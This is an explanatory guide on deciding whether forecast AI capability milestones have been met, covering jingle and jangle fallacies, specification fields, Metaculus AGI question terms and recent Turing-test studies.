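# How to decide whether a forecast AI capability has arrived under another name

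## What a capability milestone is and why its name can mislead

A capability milestone is an ability that a forecast predicts an artificial intelligence (AI) system will have, with a date or a probability attached. One example is that an AI system will build a payment website from scratch by 2028. Forecasters write such statements years ahead, and someone later has to decide whether the capability has arrived. By then it may have a different name, rely on a method nobody expected, or belong to a field the forecaster never considered. Sometimes a new product has the same name as the capability in the forecast but does much less than the forecast required.

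A milestone's name is a label a few words long. People need such labels to talk about forecasts, but whether a milestone has been reached depends on what the system does.

### Who sets milestones, and what for

Surveys of researchers supply many of the milestones in circulation. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has put its Expert Survey on Progress in AI to researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the answers of the 2,778 people who took part in the 2023 round, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. In aggregate they saw at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI systems would build the payment site, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one, and download and fine-tune a large language model on their own. (A large language model is an AI model that learns from text to predict and produce text, and most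 current general systems rest on one. To fine-tune it is to train it further for some purpose.)

The dates from such a survey depend on both the analysts' judgement and the wording of the question. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. The analysts then use their judgement to fit a continuous probability curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves into one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to date the arrival of AI with human-like breadth, reports that the 2023 survey put a 50% probability on high-level machine intelligence by 2047. AI Impacts defines this as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The review warns that other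 framings of the question, such as "full automation", produce substantially different results.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus post questions with written terms, and members enter probabilities and revise them as news comes in. Scenario writers narrate the coming years one after another, so their milestones are part of a story and may have no terms. AI companies announce targets for their own future systems, and some also set capability thresholds at which they promise extra safeguards. Such a company writes the milestone, builds the candidate (a system or published result that someone proposes as having met a milestone), and often declares whether the milestone has been met.

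People use milestones to plan, to argue about policy and to judge whose forecasts deserve attention. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares a set of forecasts for 2025 with what happened. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, who did slightly better but not by a statistically significant margin. Such a comparison depends on judging correctly which milestones were met.

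Forecasters can disagree even when the terms are clear. The review of forecasting methods cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter gave it 30%. The mathematics is about as definite as a milestone can get, so most of that gap is probably real disagreement about AI. However, "AI solving" leaves open how much human help is allowed.

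### Four things inside one label

In the payment site example, the label covers what the system does, how it does it, how well, and with what effect on the world. A judge who does not separate these can reach almost any verdict.

The task is what the system does. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes a task as a mapping from a space of inputs to a space of outputs or actions. Here the input is a written request and the output is a working site that takes payments. This description is useful because it doesn't mention language models, so a judge can recognise the same task in a very different kind of system.

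The method is how the system performs the task. A model might write every line of code, or a program might fill in templates that people wrote beforehand. "From scratch" seems to exclude the templates. But most milestones don't specify a method, and in those cases a judge shouldn't add a requirement just because the winning method looks like cheating.

A milestone needs a standard for how well the system must do the task. The standard is often a comparator, which is the person or group the system is measured against, such as a typical person or the best expert. A website good enough for a small shop might be unacceptable to a bank's security team. The standard should also cover reliability, because the same headline could describe a system that succeeds once in twenty attempts and one that succeeds nineteen times.

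A capability's effect on the world is separate from the capability itself. Carro and colleagues exclude this effect from capability evaluation and assign it to "impact evaluations", which measure what happens once people are using the system. Epoch AI likewise notes that large gains on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, may or may not lead to broader effects on society. Labels that sound like occupations cause the most confusion here. If someone forecasts an "automated bookkeeper" but the forecast's terms require only correct accounts, the fact that bookkeepers still have jobs is not evidence against the forecast.

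The choice of verb can also affect whether a milestone counts as met. The preprint of the 2023 survey describes AI systems "achieving" the milestones by 2028. In the journal version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues write of the milestones "being feasible" for AI by that year. Suppose that in 2028 several models could clearly build the payment site, but nobody has had one do it. The milestone would be met under the journal's wording but open to doubt under the preprint's, even though both versions report the same answers from researchers.

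### The jangle fallacy and the jingle fallacy

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI forecasters did, and they have names for the two mistakes people make. The jangle fallacy is assuming two things are different because they have different names, and the jingle fallacy is assuming two things are the same because they share a name.

Both terms come from early twentieth-century work on mental measurement. American schools in the 1920s gave pupils intelligence tests and achievement tests, and many educators thought the gap between a child's two scores was meaningful. Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, thought this was mostly a mistake. He calculated that at least 90% of what general achievement tests measured was the same in nature as what intelligence tests measured. People treated the two things as different because the words sounded different, and he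 proposed calling this the "jangle" fallacy.

Kelley took the other term, "jingle", from earlier writers. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had pointed out in 1904 that "college student" covers part-time and full-time students, those in residence and those on extension courses, beginners and graduates, so the single expression wrongly suggests a single concept. Kelley reports that Thorndike quoted a Professor Aikins as calling this the "jingle" fallacy. Today's literature usually credits Thorndike with jingle and Kelley with jangle, as Hartman (2026) does in *Beyond redundancy*. Kelley's text supports crediting him with jangle, but by his account Aikins seems to have supplied the name "jingle", which Thorndike then passed on.

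Kelley measured how far achievement and intelligence overlapped, and did not claim they were identical. He accepted comparing them in two situations. The first was when the measured gap was very large, though even then he discounted it heavily. A measured ratio of 140 between achievement age and mental age probably meant a true ratio somewhere between 110 and 120. The second was when the achievement was a special skill, such as music or handwriting, which overlaps less with general intelligence. Matching a milestone can also be a matter of degree. A candidate may meet nine-tenths of the terms, with all the disagreement about the remaining tenth.

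An invented example shows how the jangle fallacy can affect a forecast. In 2021 someone predicts that by 2026 there will be an "automatic botanist", a system that names any wild British plant from a photograph as reliably as the volunteers who keep the county plant records. In 2025 an insurance firm starts selling farmers a "weed-risk scorer". To price the risk, the software first names every plant in the photograph, and in a trial it is as reliable as the county recorders. The reviewer of the forecast looks for an "automatic botanist", finds none and marks the prediction as failed.

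A reviewer could commit the jingle fallacy when checking a forecast that an "AI travel agent" will, by 2026, book and pay for a whole trip and rebook it without human help when an airline cancels a flight. If a company launches a product called AI Travel Agent that only suggests hotels and links to them, the reviewer might see the name in the news and mark the forecast as correct.

Hartman complains that his own field, the psychology of organisations, worries too much about jangle and too little about jingle. He attributes this to convenience, because standard statistical methods such as factor analysis are good at detecting when two questionnaires overlap but poor at detecting when one name has two meanings. In AI forecasting, jangle may well be the more neglected error. A jingle error usually comes with a press release, and rivals and sceptics have every reason to examine the claim. A jangle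 error can go unnoticed because nobody makes a claim to examine. Nobody at the insurance firm has heard of the botanist forecast, so nobody proposes the candidate and no dispute arises.

Labels borrowed from human psychology are especially likely to cause jingle, the error of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. When people hear that a person can reason, they expect a range of related abilities, usually with good reason. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) warns that they draw the same broad inferences about a language model that has passed a "reasoning" test. Whether those inferences are justified depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability its makers say it measures.

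"Understanding" is a harder case because people mean different things by it. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, give the example of the word "door". One person may use it correctly in sentences, another may point to a door, and a third may open the door when someone with a heavy load says the word. All three understand the word, in different senses. Sahlgren and Carlsson were responding to the claim that language models could not really understand language. They argued that the models had one kind of understanding, knowledge of how language is structured, and were never built to have the rest. They added that if understanding means grasping a speaker's intention, a scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables would understand more than a language model that reads nearly as well as a person. The systems they discussed worked mainly with text. Many later ones also take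 in images and operate software, so some of the limits they acknowledged no longer apply, but a forecast that AI will "understand language" is no easier to judge.

*Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* describes an attempt to have a machine compare names with contents in psychological questionnaires. The researchers turned the names of the scales and their contents into embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and looked for mismatches. Similar names with dissimilar contents suggested jingle, and dissimilar names with similar contents suggested jangle. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives an example of each from personality research. Two measures are both called "orderliness", but one includes the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything". "Grit" and "conscientiousness"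 may be two names for one trait. The embedding method needs a cut-off for how similar is similar enough, and the researchers found no single right one. The number of fallacies they counted varied with the cut-off, although the proportion of jingle to jangle stayed much the same. Hartman would use such tools to suggest hypotheses but not to decide between them. This seems right for milestones as well, because a similarity score can turn up the weed-risk scorer, but whether it counts depends only on the terms of the forecast.

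Those terms must be set before anyone looks at a candidate. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes this discipline for designers of AI tests. They first state the capability claim as engineers and the public use it. They then identify its assumptions and work out what a system and its surroundings would need if those assumptions held. Finally, they ask whether the proposed test can distinguish the capability from behaviour that merely resembles it. For the invented travel agent, this last question rules out a test that never cancels a flight, because such a test could not distinguish a list of hotel links from the start of a booking.

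### Resolution and the Brier score

Resolution is the formal decision on how a forecast question came out. A yes-or-no question resolves to 1 if the milestone was met by the date and 0 if it was not. Who or what makes that decision affects what a forecast means. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a standing panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and one of the panel's questions resolves on what the panelists themselves will later say. On average, the experts expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The institute's report at first gave this figure as the probability of that scenario, but it is a predicted share of panelists, and a person can be nearly certain that a minority of colleagues will call progress rapid. The institute restored the original wording after criticism, notably from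 the blogger titotal.

Once questions have resolved, the Brier score measures how close the probabilities came. It is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (forecast − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gave a probability of 0.9 to the plant-naming milestone, 0.2 to the travel milestone, and 0.6 to a third milestone that everyone agrees was met. The table shows the forecaster's score when the reviewer judges the first two milestones correctly and when the reviewer misjudges both because of their names.

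| Milestone | Forecast | Correct outcome | Squared error | Outcome by name alone | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants named from photographs | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Whole trip booked and rebooked | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Third milestone | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Brier score (mean) | | | 0.07 | | 0.54 |

The jangle error alone would raise the score from 0.07 to 0.34, and the jingle error alone would raise it to 0.27. Either is enough to make a good forecaster look worse than someone who always answers 50%. Together, the two errors would also give a rival who had said 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6 a score of 0.07 instead of the correct 0.54. Three questions are far too few to rank anybody, but adding more does not help if the reviewer keeps making the same kind of mistake, because errors in the same direction do not average out.

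Judging a milestone therefore begins with writing down its full terms: the task, the standard, the permitted systems, the conditions, the date and the judge. The judge then searches for candidates under other names and in other fields, and tests each one against the terms, including those achieved by an unexpected method. Next, the judge weighs any benchmark scores, which are evidence about a capability but vary in strength with the test. Company announcements need the same treatment, and the judge also has to establish what the company meant by its own milestone. If people still disagree, the judge has to find out whether they differ over the facts or the terms, and settle the dispute accordingly. The judge revises the forecast only after reaching a verdict, and then considers how far meeting or missing one milestone should move the dates of the others.

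## Writing out what the milestone requires

A milestone's specification is its full terms. A forecaster can write the specification along with the forecast, but a judge often has only a sentence or two and must work out the rest. Either can use a form with eight fields. The last column gives one possible specification for an AI system that builds a payment website from scratch.

| Field | What it settles | Entry for the payment site |
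|---|---|---|
| Task | What goes in and what must come out | A written request goes in; a working site that takes card payments comes out |
| Standard and comparator | How well, how often, and compared with whom | As good as a freelance web developer's site, on nine requests out of ten |
| Permitted systems | What kind of system may count | Any software, including several models working together |
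| Inputs and tools | What the system may see and use | The request, a web browser and a test account with a payment company |
| Permitted human help | What people may do during the work | Nothing after the request |
| Verb | Whether the ability must be feasible, demonstrated or deployed | Demonstrated |
| Date | The deadline, and the event that must come before it | First public demonstration by 31 December 2028 |
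| Judge | Who decides, and how | Two named developers with no stake in the result, and a third if they disagree |

If the task field is blank, a judge has only the name to go by, and both jingle and jangle errors become likely.

People can believe they agree on a standard when they don't. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people who define general AI as matching humans at most tasks can still disagree about which tasks count and which humans set the standard. People can also disagree about how reliably a system must perform. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *AGI When?* depends on an AI system passing a high-quality Turing test. One trader wondered what percentage "reliably" would mean, and whether the committee would want more evidence than two judges out of three.

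If nobody has specified which systems count, someone can meet the milestone by wiring together four programs that each do one part of the job. That is fine for a shop owner who just wants a website, but not for a forecaster who chose building a website as a sign of general ability.

The inputs and tools a model is given can be enough to determine whether it passes a test. A model may find a mathematics exam easier as typed text than as photographs of the pages. Models are also tested inside a harness, the software that supplies their tools, memory and instructions, and a model with a calculator may pass an exam that it would fail without one. If the written milestone doesn't specify the inputs and tools, two testers can correctly report opposite results for the same model.

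The fields for human help and the verb are easy to forget. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* describes a January 2026 prediction that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Months later, its author decided that the prediction had clearly failed, then found the matter more ambiguous. The short wording leaves open whether a mathematician may choose the problem, check the proof or write the paper. The verb is also loose, because a system might be able to get a paper accepted before one has been accepted. A feasible capability counts as demonstrated once someone has shown a system doing the task, and as deployed once people rely on it in ordinary work. Years can separate these stages, so if the verb is left out, one reviewer can call a forecast early and another late.

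The milestone needs to specify which event must happen by the deadline. A company might finish a system in March and announce it in September, and an outside group might not confirm its abilities until the following year.

Two more Manifold markets, both on artificial general intelligence (AGI), ran into trouble because they had no proper judge. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* left the outcome to agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased. The creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, so the traders had to discuss whether to copy another market's outcome.

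### Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first such system, and it closes in 2200. Metaculus once titled it *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, but the terms already included the same kind of Turing test. A reader who saw only the two titles would think that Metaculus had switched to an easier milestone.

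The terms, which appear in full in Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), require a single unified software system that can do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a former chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading;
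- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam (the American college entrance test) from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

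"Unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game. The author added that this requirement was meant to rule out a set of specialised sub-systems put together for these tests.

This specification is much fuller than most milestones have, but filling in the form still exposes weak spots. The comparator is inconsistent because the terms describe all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, yet by definition about three-quarters of the students who took the SAT scored below the required mark. The terms also don't cover human help, so a judge has to decide whether researchers may coach the system before a Turing test. The verb is mixed because the question can resolve either when someone demonstrates a system that meets the criteria or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that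 an existing system can meet them. A developer could therefore resolve the question without anyone running the tests in public.

If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author chooses two AI experts in good faith, and the three of them settle it by majority vote. The terms contain no rule for replacing the author, which matters because the question could stay open until 2200.

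### What recent Turing tests show

In a Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. Hugh Loebner founded an annual contest of this kind in 1991. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from 2023, describes the 2018 final, in which four interrogators each held four 25-minute rounds, questioning one chatbot and one human per round. A chatbot had to fool half of the interrogators to win silver. That year's winner, Mitsuku, took only the bronze medal, and the post's author thought from the transcripts that it was nowhere near winning silver.

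Language models have improved enormously since then, and three recent groups of experiments bear on the criterion.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with American undergraduates and paid online participants. They gave some models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of games when it had this persona and 36% when it didn't. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona in 56% of games. To check that interrogators were paying attention, the researchers also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which was picked in 23% of its games. In a second experiment with 15-minute games, interrogators picked GPT-5 with the persona 59% of the time.

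The missing field for human help matters because the persona affects who wins. GPT-4.5 beats the humans in these short games when a researcher may write it a character to play, but it usually loses when it may have only basic instructions and background information. Jones and Bergen argue that the persona doesn't undermine the result, since every AI system needs some instructions. That seems fair for a Turing test in general, but a forecaster who wanted to know whether a system could work out for itself how to seem human would have reason to object.

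In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) dealt with this problem by asking the model to write its own role. They ran their test in Finnish in May 2026, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the imitator, and expected it to fail because models see much less Finnish than English in training. In 36 completed games, 17 interrogators identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. One reason for the wrong choices was that interrogators took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. They relied on this clue 23 times and were right only twice.

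The Finnish model passed because the interrogators' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. This is a lenient rule with so few games. A rough calculation from the published average and spread gives a 95% range that includes an accuracy of about two in three. The evidence for GPT-4.5 is stronger because GPT-4.5 beat the human participants by a clear margin in hundreds of games.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people fail to spot AI writing because it has become the same as human writing or because they miss the differences. Across two series of studies, more than 3,800 people read pairs of answers to questions about short stories and had to tell which answer was by a human and which was by a GPT model. They did worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4, but still better than chance. A statistical model using only features such as length,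 punctuation and typing errors separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5 was also far better than the participants at telling the two apart.

| Test | Length | Interrogators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner final, 2018 format | Four rounds of 25 minutes | Four experts | Silver for fooling half of them |
| Jones and Bergen, first experiments | Up to 5 minutes | Undergraduates and online participants | GPT-4.5 with a persona chosen as the human in 73% of games |
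| Jones and Bergen, longer games | 15 minutes | Online participants | GPT-5 with a persona chosen in 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, usually about five questions | Volunteers from a university's participant database | 17 right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |
| Zhao and colleagues | Pairs of written answers, no conversation | Over 3,800 people across both series | Better than chance against GPT-5 |

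None of the recent tests combined expert interrogators with long live questioning, as the 2018 final did. Metaculus's administrators have treated this difference as important, reading the criterion as an adversarial test by reasonably well-informed interrogators. An expert panel would probably catch GPT-5 more often than these volunteers did, but this is uncertain, and no one has tested how large the advantage would be. Zhao and colleagues found that someone who knows where to look can detect the differences, at least in written answers. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the model to ignore its instructions, which an expert would probably try early. But people who knew more about language models were no better at spotting them in these experiments, and tripling the time did not help. Jones and Bergen leave both expert interrogators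 and hour-long games to future work.

For each criterion, a judge should therefore record whether a system has met it, failed it or not been tested on it. Mitsuku entered the Loebner final and failed to win silver. GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 passed easier or different tests, but those experiments did not test them under Metaculus's terms. The distinction affects the forecast because a system that has failed needs improvement, whereas an untested one may pass as soon as someone organises the test.

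### What the end of the Loebner contest changes

The Loebner Prize contest last ran in 2019, in a new format without interrogators. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), depended on the contest itself. Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" in October 2021, about a month after opening it. An earlier question tied to a contest, *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, also resolved as "Ambiguous".

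The "weakly general" question is in a better position because it requires a test of the Loebner type, which anyone can stage. But an organiser no longer chooses the interrogators, briefs the human participants or publishes the rules each year. Whoever stages the test has to make those choices, and each can make the test easier or harder. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* notes, for instance, that interrogators who knew the human participants would have a considerable advantage.

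A single contest is also weak evidence of whether a chatbot meets the silver standard. A chatbot that imitates people perfectly, so that each of four interrogators can only guess, would fool at least two of them and win silver 11 times in 16, or about 69% of the time. ELIZA won 23% of its games against Jones and Bergen's interrogators. Against four people who were equally easy to fool, it would win silver in almost one contest out of four. "Reliably" therefore has to mean repeated success, but the terms don't give a number of contests or a pass rate.

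Metaculus has since put more of the conditions in a question's title. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was still open in October 2025. Forecasters can see from the title that a five-minute chat with a stranger would not count.

### The other criteria

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can interpret only by knowing something about the world. In "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", the reader has to work out that "it" means the jug. The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge wanted to prevent systems from succeeding by using statistics from large collections of text, but statistical methods did far better than anticipated, according to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*. Language models learn from such collections, which is why the word "robust" matters so much in the Metaculus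 question. The terms name one dataset, Winogrande, but allow any comparable set on which humans score at least 90%. A system could score above 90% on one such set and below it on another, so a judge should name the set before looking at scores.

The SAT criterion has a clear pass mark and a condition that outsiders can hardly check. A high score counts only if the system saw fewer than ten SAT exams in training. A developer that trained its model on a large part of the web may not know how many exams the training data contained. The criterion allows other mathematics problems in the data if they are "arguably distinct" from SAT exams, and judges could disagree about which problems qualify. Even a perfect score on an exam given as page images would not show that the system had met the whole criterion. A judge could record the score requirement as met and the training condition as unverified.

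In Montezuma's Revenge the player has to explore rooms full of traps, and the criterion is the number of rooms explored, not the points scored. The word "learn" is harder to judge. The 100-hour limit applies to play, but the terms do not mention written guides to the game, which a language model may have read in training. A strict judge might say that such a model knew the layout before it started playing. However, the terms restrict training material for the SAT but not for the game, so a judge who excluded the model for this reason would be adding a rule.

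The milestone requires one unified system, so no one can combine the best results of different models. By the time Jones and Bergen ran their longer games, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, the model with their best Turing test result. A later model's success at the Atari game cannot be added to GPT-4.5's success at conversation. The harness makes this harder to judge, because a model could chat with a persona in one test and control a game through special software in another, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that was one system or two. One trader in the "weak AGI" market bet against success by the end of 2025 because of the game and the requirement for a unified system.

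### An open question does not mean an unmet milestone

In October 2026, Metaculus still listed the "weakly general" question without a result, although forecasters' median date had moved up to September 2027, from June 2028 in a June 2026 listing. The cause is only that nobody has triggered a resolution. No public body has the job of running the four tests together, and a company has little commercial reason to test a model on an old Atari game when its customers use the model for office work.

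The terms also date the resolution to the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judges accept it much later. A system announced in 2026 but accepted in 2028 would give the question a 2026 resolution date. Until 2028, a reviewer would be wrong to treat the open question as proof that no such system exists.

### The stronger question, and whether either one means "general AI"

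Metaculus's second question, on the first "general AI system", was also unresolved in October 2026. A Manifold market with the same title, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, reproduces its terms. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text, and the interrogators must try hard to unmask the machine. It must also be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, given suitable robotic equipment. On a large set of exam questions from many subjects, it must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Like the weaker question, this one requires a unified system.

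The stronger question removes much of the doubt about the Turing test because its terms include "two hours" and "adversarial". Even the longest Finnish games lasted only 100 minutes, and they used text only. The model car adds physical work, which the weaker question doesn't require. For the weaker question, the author and two experts vote only if there is a dispute about a system. The stronger question is resolved by a demonstration, a developer's statement or a majority vote of such a panel, whichever comes first.

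Critics object that neither question captures what people mean by general AI. A developer could train one language model specifically on exam questions, Winograd schemas and a particular video game. It would be technically unified, because one network would handle all three, but it might be poor at everything else. The creator of a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, worried that a system unable to develop new abilities for itself might qualify even under the stronger terms. Traders put the chance that the terms were too weak at 76%, but only a handful of people took part, and the market will resolve on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets Metaculus's terms AGI.

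The objection is right about the label but less convincing about the terms, because the weaker question calls for a single system "applicable to many problems", and a panel could use that phrase to reject a model trained only for the tests. The terms can also be too strict. A system that could do most office jobs would fail the weaker question if it never learned to play Montezuma's Revenge. Metaculus's dates are therefore forecasts about particular sets of tests, and someone who quotes them as the date of "AGI" in a wider sense commits the jingle fallacy.

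### Choosing a milestone worth specifying

A complete form can still describe a useless milestone. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman set out four requirements for a good one. It should be clear and easy to evaluate, indicate real effects on the economy and society, and measure the thing of interest directly rather than an easier substitute. It should also not allow "degenerate solutions", which meet the wording through a fluke or a loophole.

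Newman's example of a substitute is the bar exam, which GPT-4 could pass in 2023 even though it lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. His example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book written by a simple program called Racter and published in 1984. It would have met a milestone for the first published fiction by an AI system, but it attracted attention only because a computer had written it. Newman attributes early "passes" of the Turing test mostly to unqualified interrogators, and the recent ones are open to the same doubt.

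The Metaculus question is fairly clear but meets the other requirements badly. Nobody needs an AI system to sit an old SAT paper, and all four tests are substitutes for something broader. Newman proposes replacing such substitutes with real tasks that people already pay for or need done, though he ran into another problem when he tried to write milestones this way.

One of Newman's candidate milestones was the share of open requests for improvements to public software projects that an AI system could complete. The requests are real work, ranging from spelling corrections to projects that take years, and the percentage is easy to understand. But once AI systems can complete the easy requests, people will use them to do so, leaving only the requests that AI cannot handle. The measured percentage will stay close to zero however much the systems improve. Newman calls such milestones "self-polluting".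 The same thing happens with freelance work, where jobs that AI can do disappear from the market, and with whole occupations, whose duties shift towards whatever AI cannot yet do.

Newman's friend David Glazer suggested counting the share of completed requests that AI had handled without human help. That would measure the combined effect of AI tools after the fact, but it couldn't test one new system. Freezing today's list of requests would give a fixed test, but Newman thought this impractical because the project maintainers who accept or reject the work can't be held fixed too, and solutions may leak into later training data. Of all his candidates, he thought only two met every requirement: excelling at the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house.

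A Turing test has a similar problem. Jones and Bergen expect results to change as people revise their ideas about how machines behave, and the Finnish interrogators' outdated ideas helped the machine. If people learn that models can write slang, a system that passed in 2026 might fail in 2028 without having changed. The specification should therefore include when the interrogators were recruited and what they knew about machines.

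Another approach replaces the label "general AI" with a description of the situation people are concerned about. A "self-sufficient AI population", for example, would be a group of AI systems, together with the machines they control, that could keep running without people. It would have to produce electricity, make and replace computer chips, and repair its own robots and data centres.

This description fills in several fields that "general AI" leaves open. It allows no human help. It needs no human comparator, because the systems either keep going or break down. Any number of systems may count, and they need not be unified. An exam score would not meet the requirement, nor would a system that excelled at conversation but could not replace a failed electrical transformer.

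The verb and the judge become harder to specify, though. Nobody will withdraw all human labour from the economy to test whether the machines survive, so the milestone has to be "feasible", and the judge has to decide without a full demonstration. A forecaster could add smaller, observable milestones, such as a data centre or chip factory that runs for a year with no human worker on site. Each would need its own eight entries, including whether the people who deliver spare parts count as human help.

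## Searching for the capability under other names and in other fields

With the terms written down, a judge can look for systems that might meet them. Searching for the milestone's name finds only systems whose makers used that name. Mathematicians face an extreme version of this difficulty. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, started a website that collects and numbers the many hundreds of problems Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) points out that the numbers are useless for finding work from before 2024, because older papers don't contain them. To find out whether a problem has already been solved, mathematicians have to search for its content.

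### How to search without the name

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario, published *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In it, people dream of an AI assistant with a "smart buyer" skill. The user would type "Buy me a USB stick", and the assistant would search the web, perhaps compare prices and reviews, and make the purchase.

The judge begins the search by restating this capability as an input, an output and a set of conditions. The input is one typed sentence asking for a product, and the output is a paid order for something suitable. The system has to use ordinary shopping websites, and the person does nothing between the request and the order. This description leaves out the words "assistant" and "smart buyer" so that the search doesn't depend on them.

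The judge then lists other names the capability might have. Companies might sell it as a shopping agent or automated checkout, while researchers might publish on "web navigation" or "computer use". The list also includes names for the system's parts, since a paper on filling in web forms could describe most of what the smart buyer does.

The next places to search are fields where people would build such a system for their own reasons. Asking who would pay for the output helps to find them. Retailers would, as would firms that order office supplies in bulk. Nobody would look under "AI assistant" for the programs that ticket touts have used to buy concert seats within seconds.

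For each candidate, the judge also notes what would rule it out, preferably before reading how well it performs. A ticket program fails if a programmer has to write out the steps for each website in advance, because the milestone requires it to work from a sentence in plain language. A shop's chatbot fails if it only returns a list of links. Without such notes, a judge impressed by a demonstration may excuse a missing condition.

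Language models can help with the search. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reports that mathematicians looking for earlier results usually follow long chains of references or try to "guess the correct search phrase". GPT-5 could find results in a separate field from a vague description. The researchers saw no invented references, but the model sometimes overstated partial progress. A judge can give a model a description of the capability without its name, but has to open every result it returns. Recording where and when the search was done also helps, since finding nothing after an hour in one field is weak evidence that nothing exists.

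### "Notes to self" and "bureaucracies"

Kokotajlo's essay imagined each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn, building on the year before. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said that what he had called "notes to self" was basically chain of thought, and that his "bureaucracies" were basically the same concept as agent frameworks.

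Checking the outcome against the original text of the forecast is fairer than having a forecaster who already knows the outcome match his own terms to it. Each match can succeed or fail on function, mechanism, date and the consequences the forecaster expected.

A language model produces text in small pieces, each taking one pass through the network. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo compared a single pass to a snap judgement and imagined systems that write a "stream of consciousness", with each pass leaving notes for the next. In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps and uses them as it works towards an answer. This closely matches what he imagined in both function and mechanism, though the phrase "chain of thought" came into use only after he wrote the essay.

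The date and the consequence match less well. Kokotajlo predicted the notes for 2024 and wrote that they would not work "nearly as well as hoped", because the systems would get distracted and drift into gibberish. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length in this way, which did much better than earlier models on hard mathematics and coding problems. Kokotajlo foresaw the technique but underestimated how well it would work. Someone who relied on the interview would miss this, because Kokotajlo and Collier discuss only the resemblance.

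"Bureaucracies" are a looser match. In 2021 Kokotajlo defined one as code that combines several functions, each of which gives a trained network a prompt and returns its output. In the interview he describes one agent calling another and a third reviewing the work. The older definition is broader. It would include a short program that prompts a model first to summarise a page and then to translate the summary, which few people would call an agent framework.

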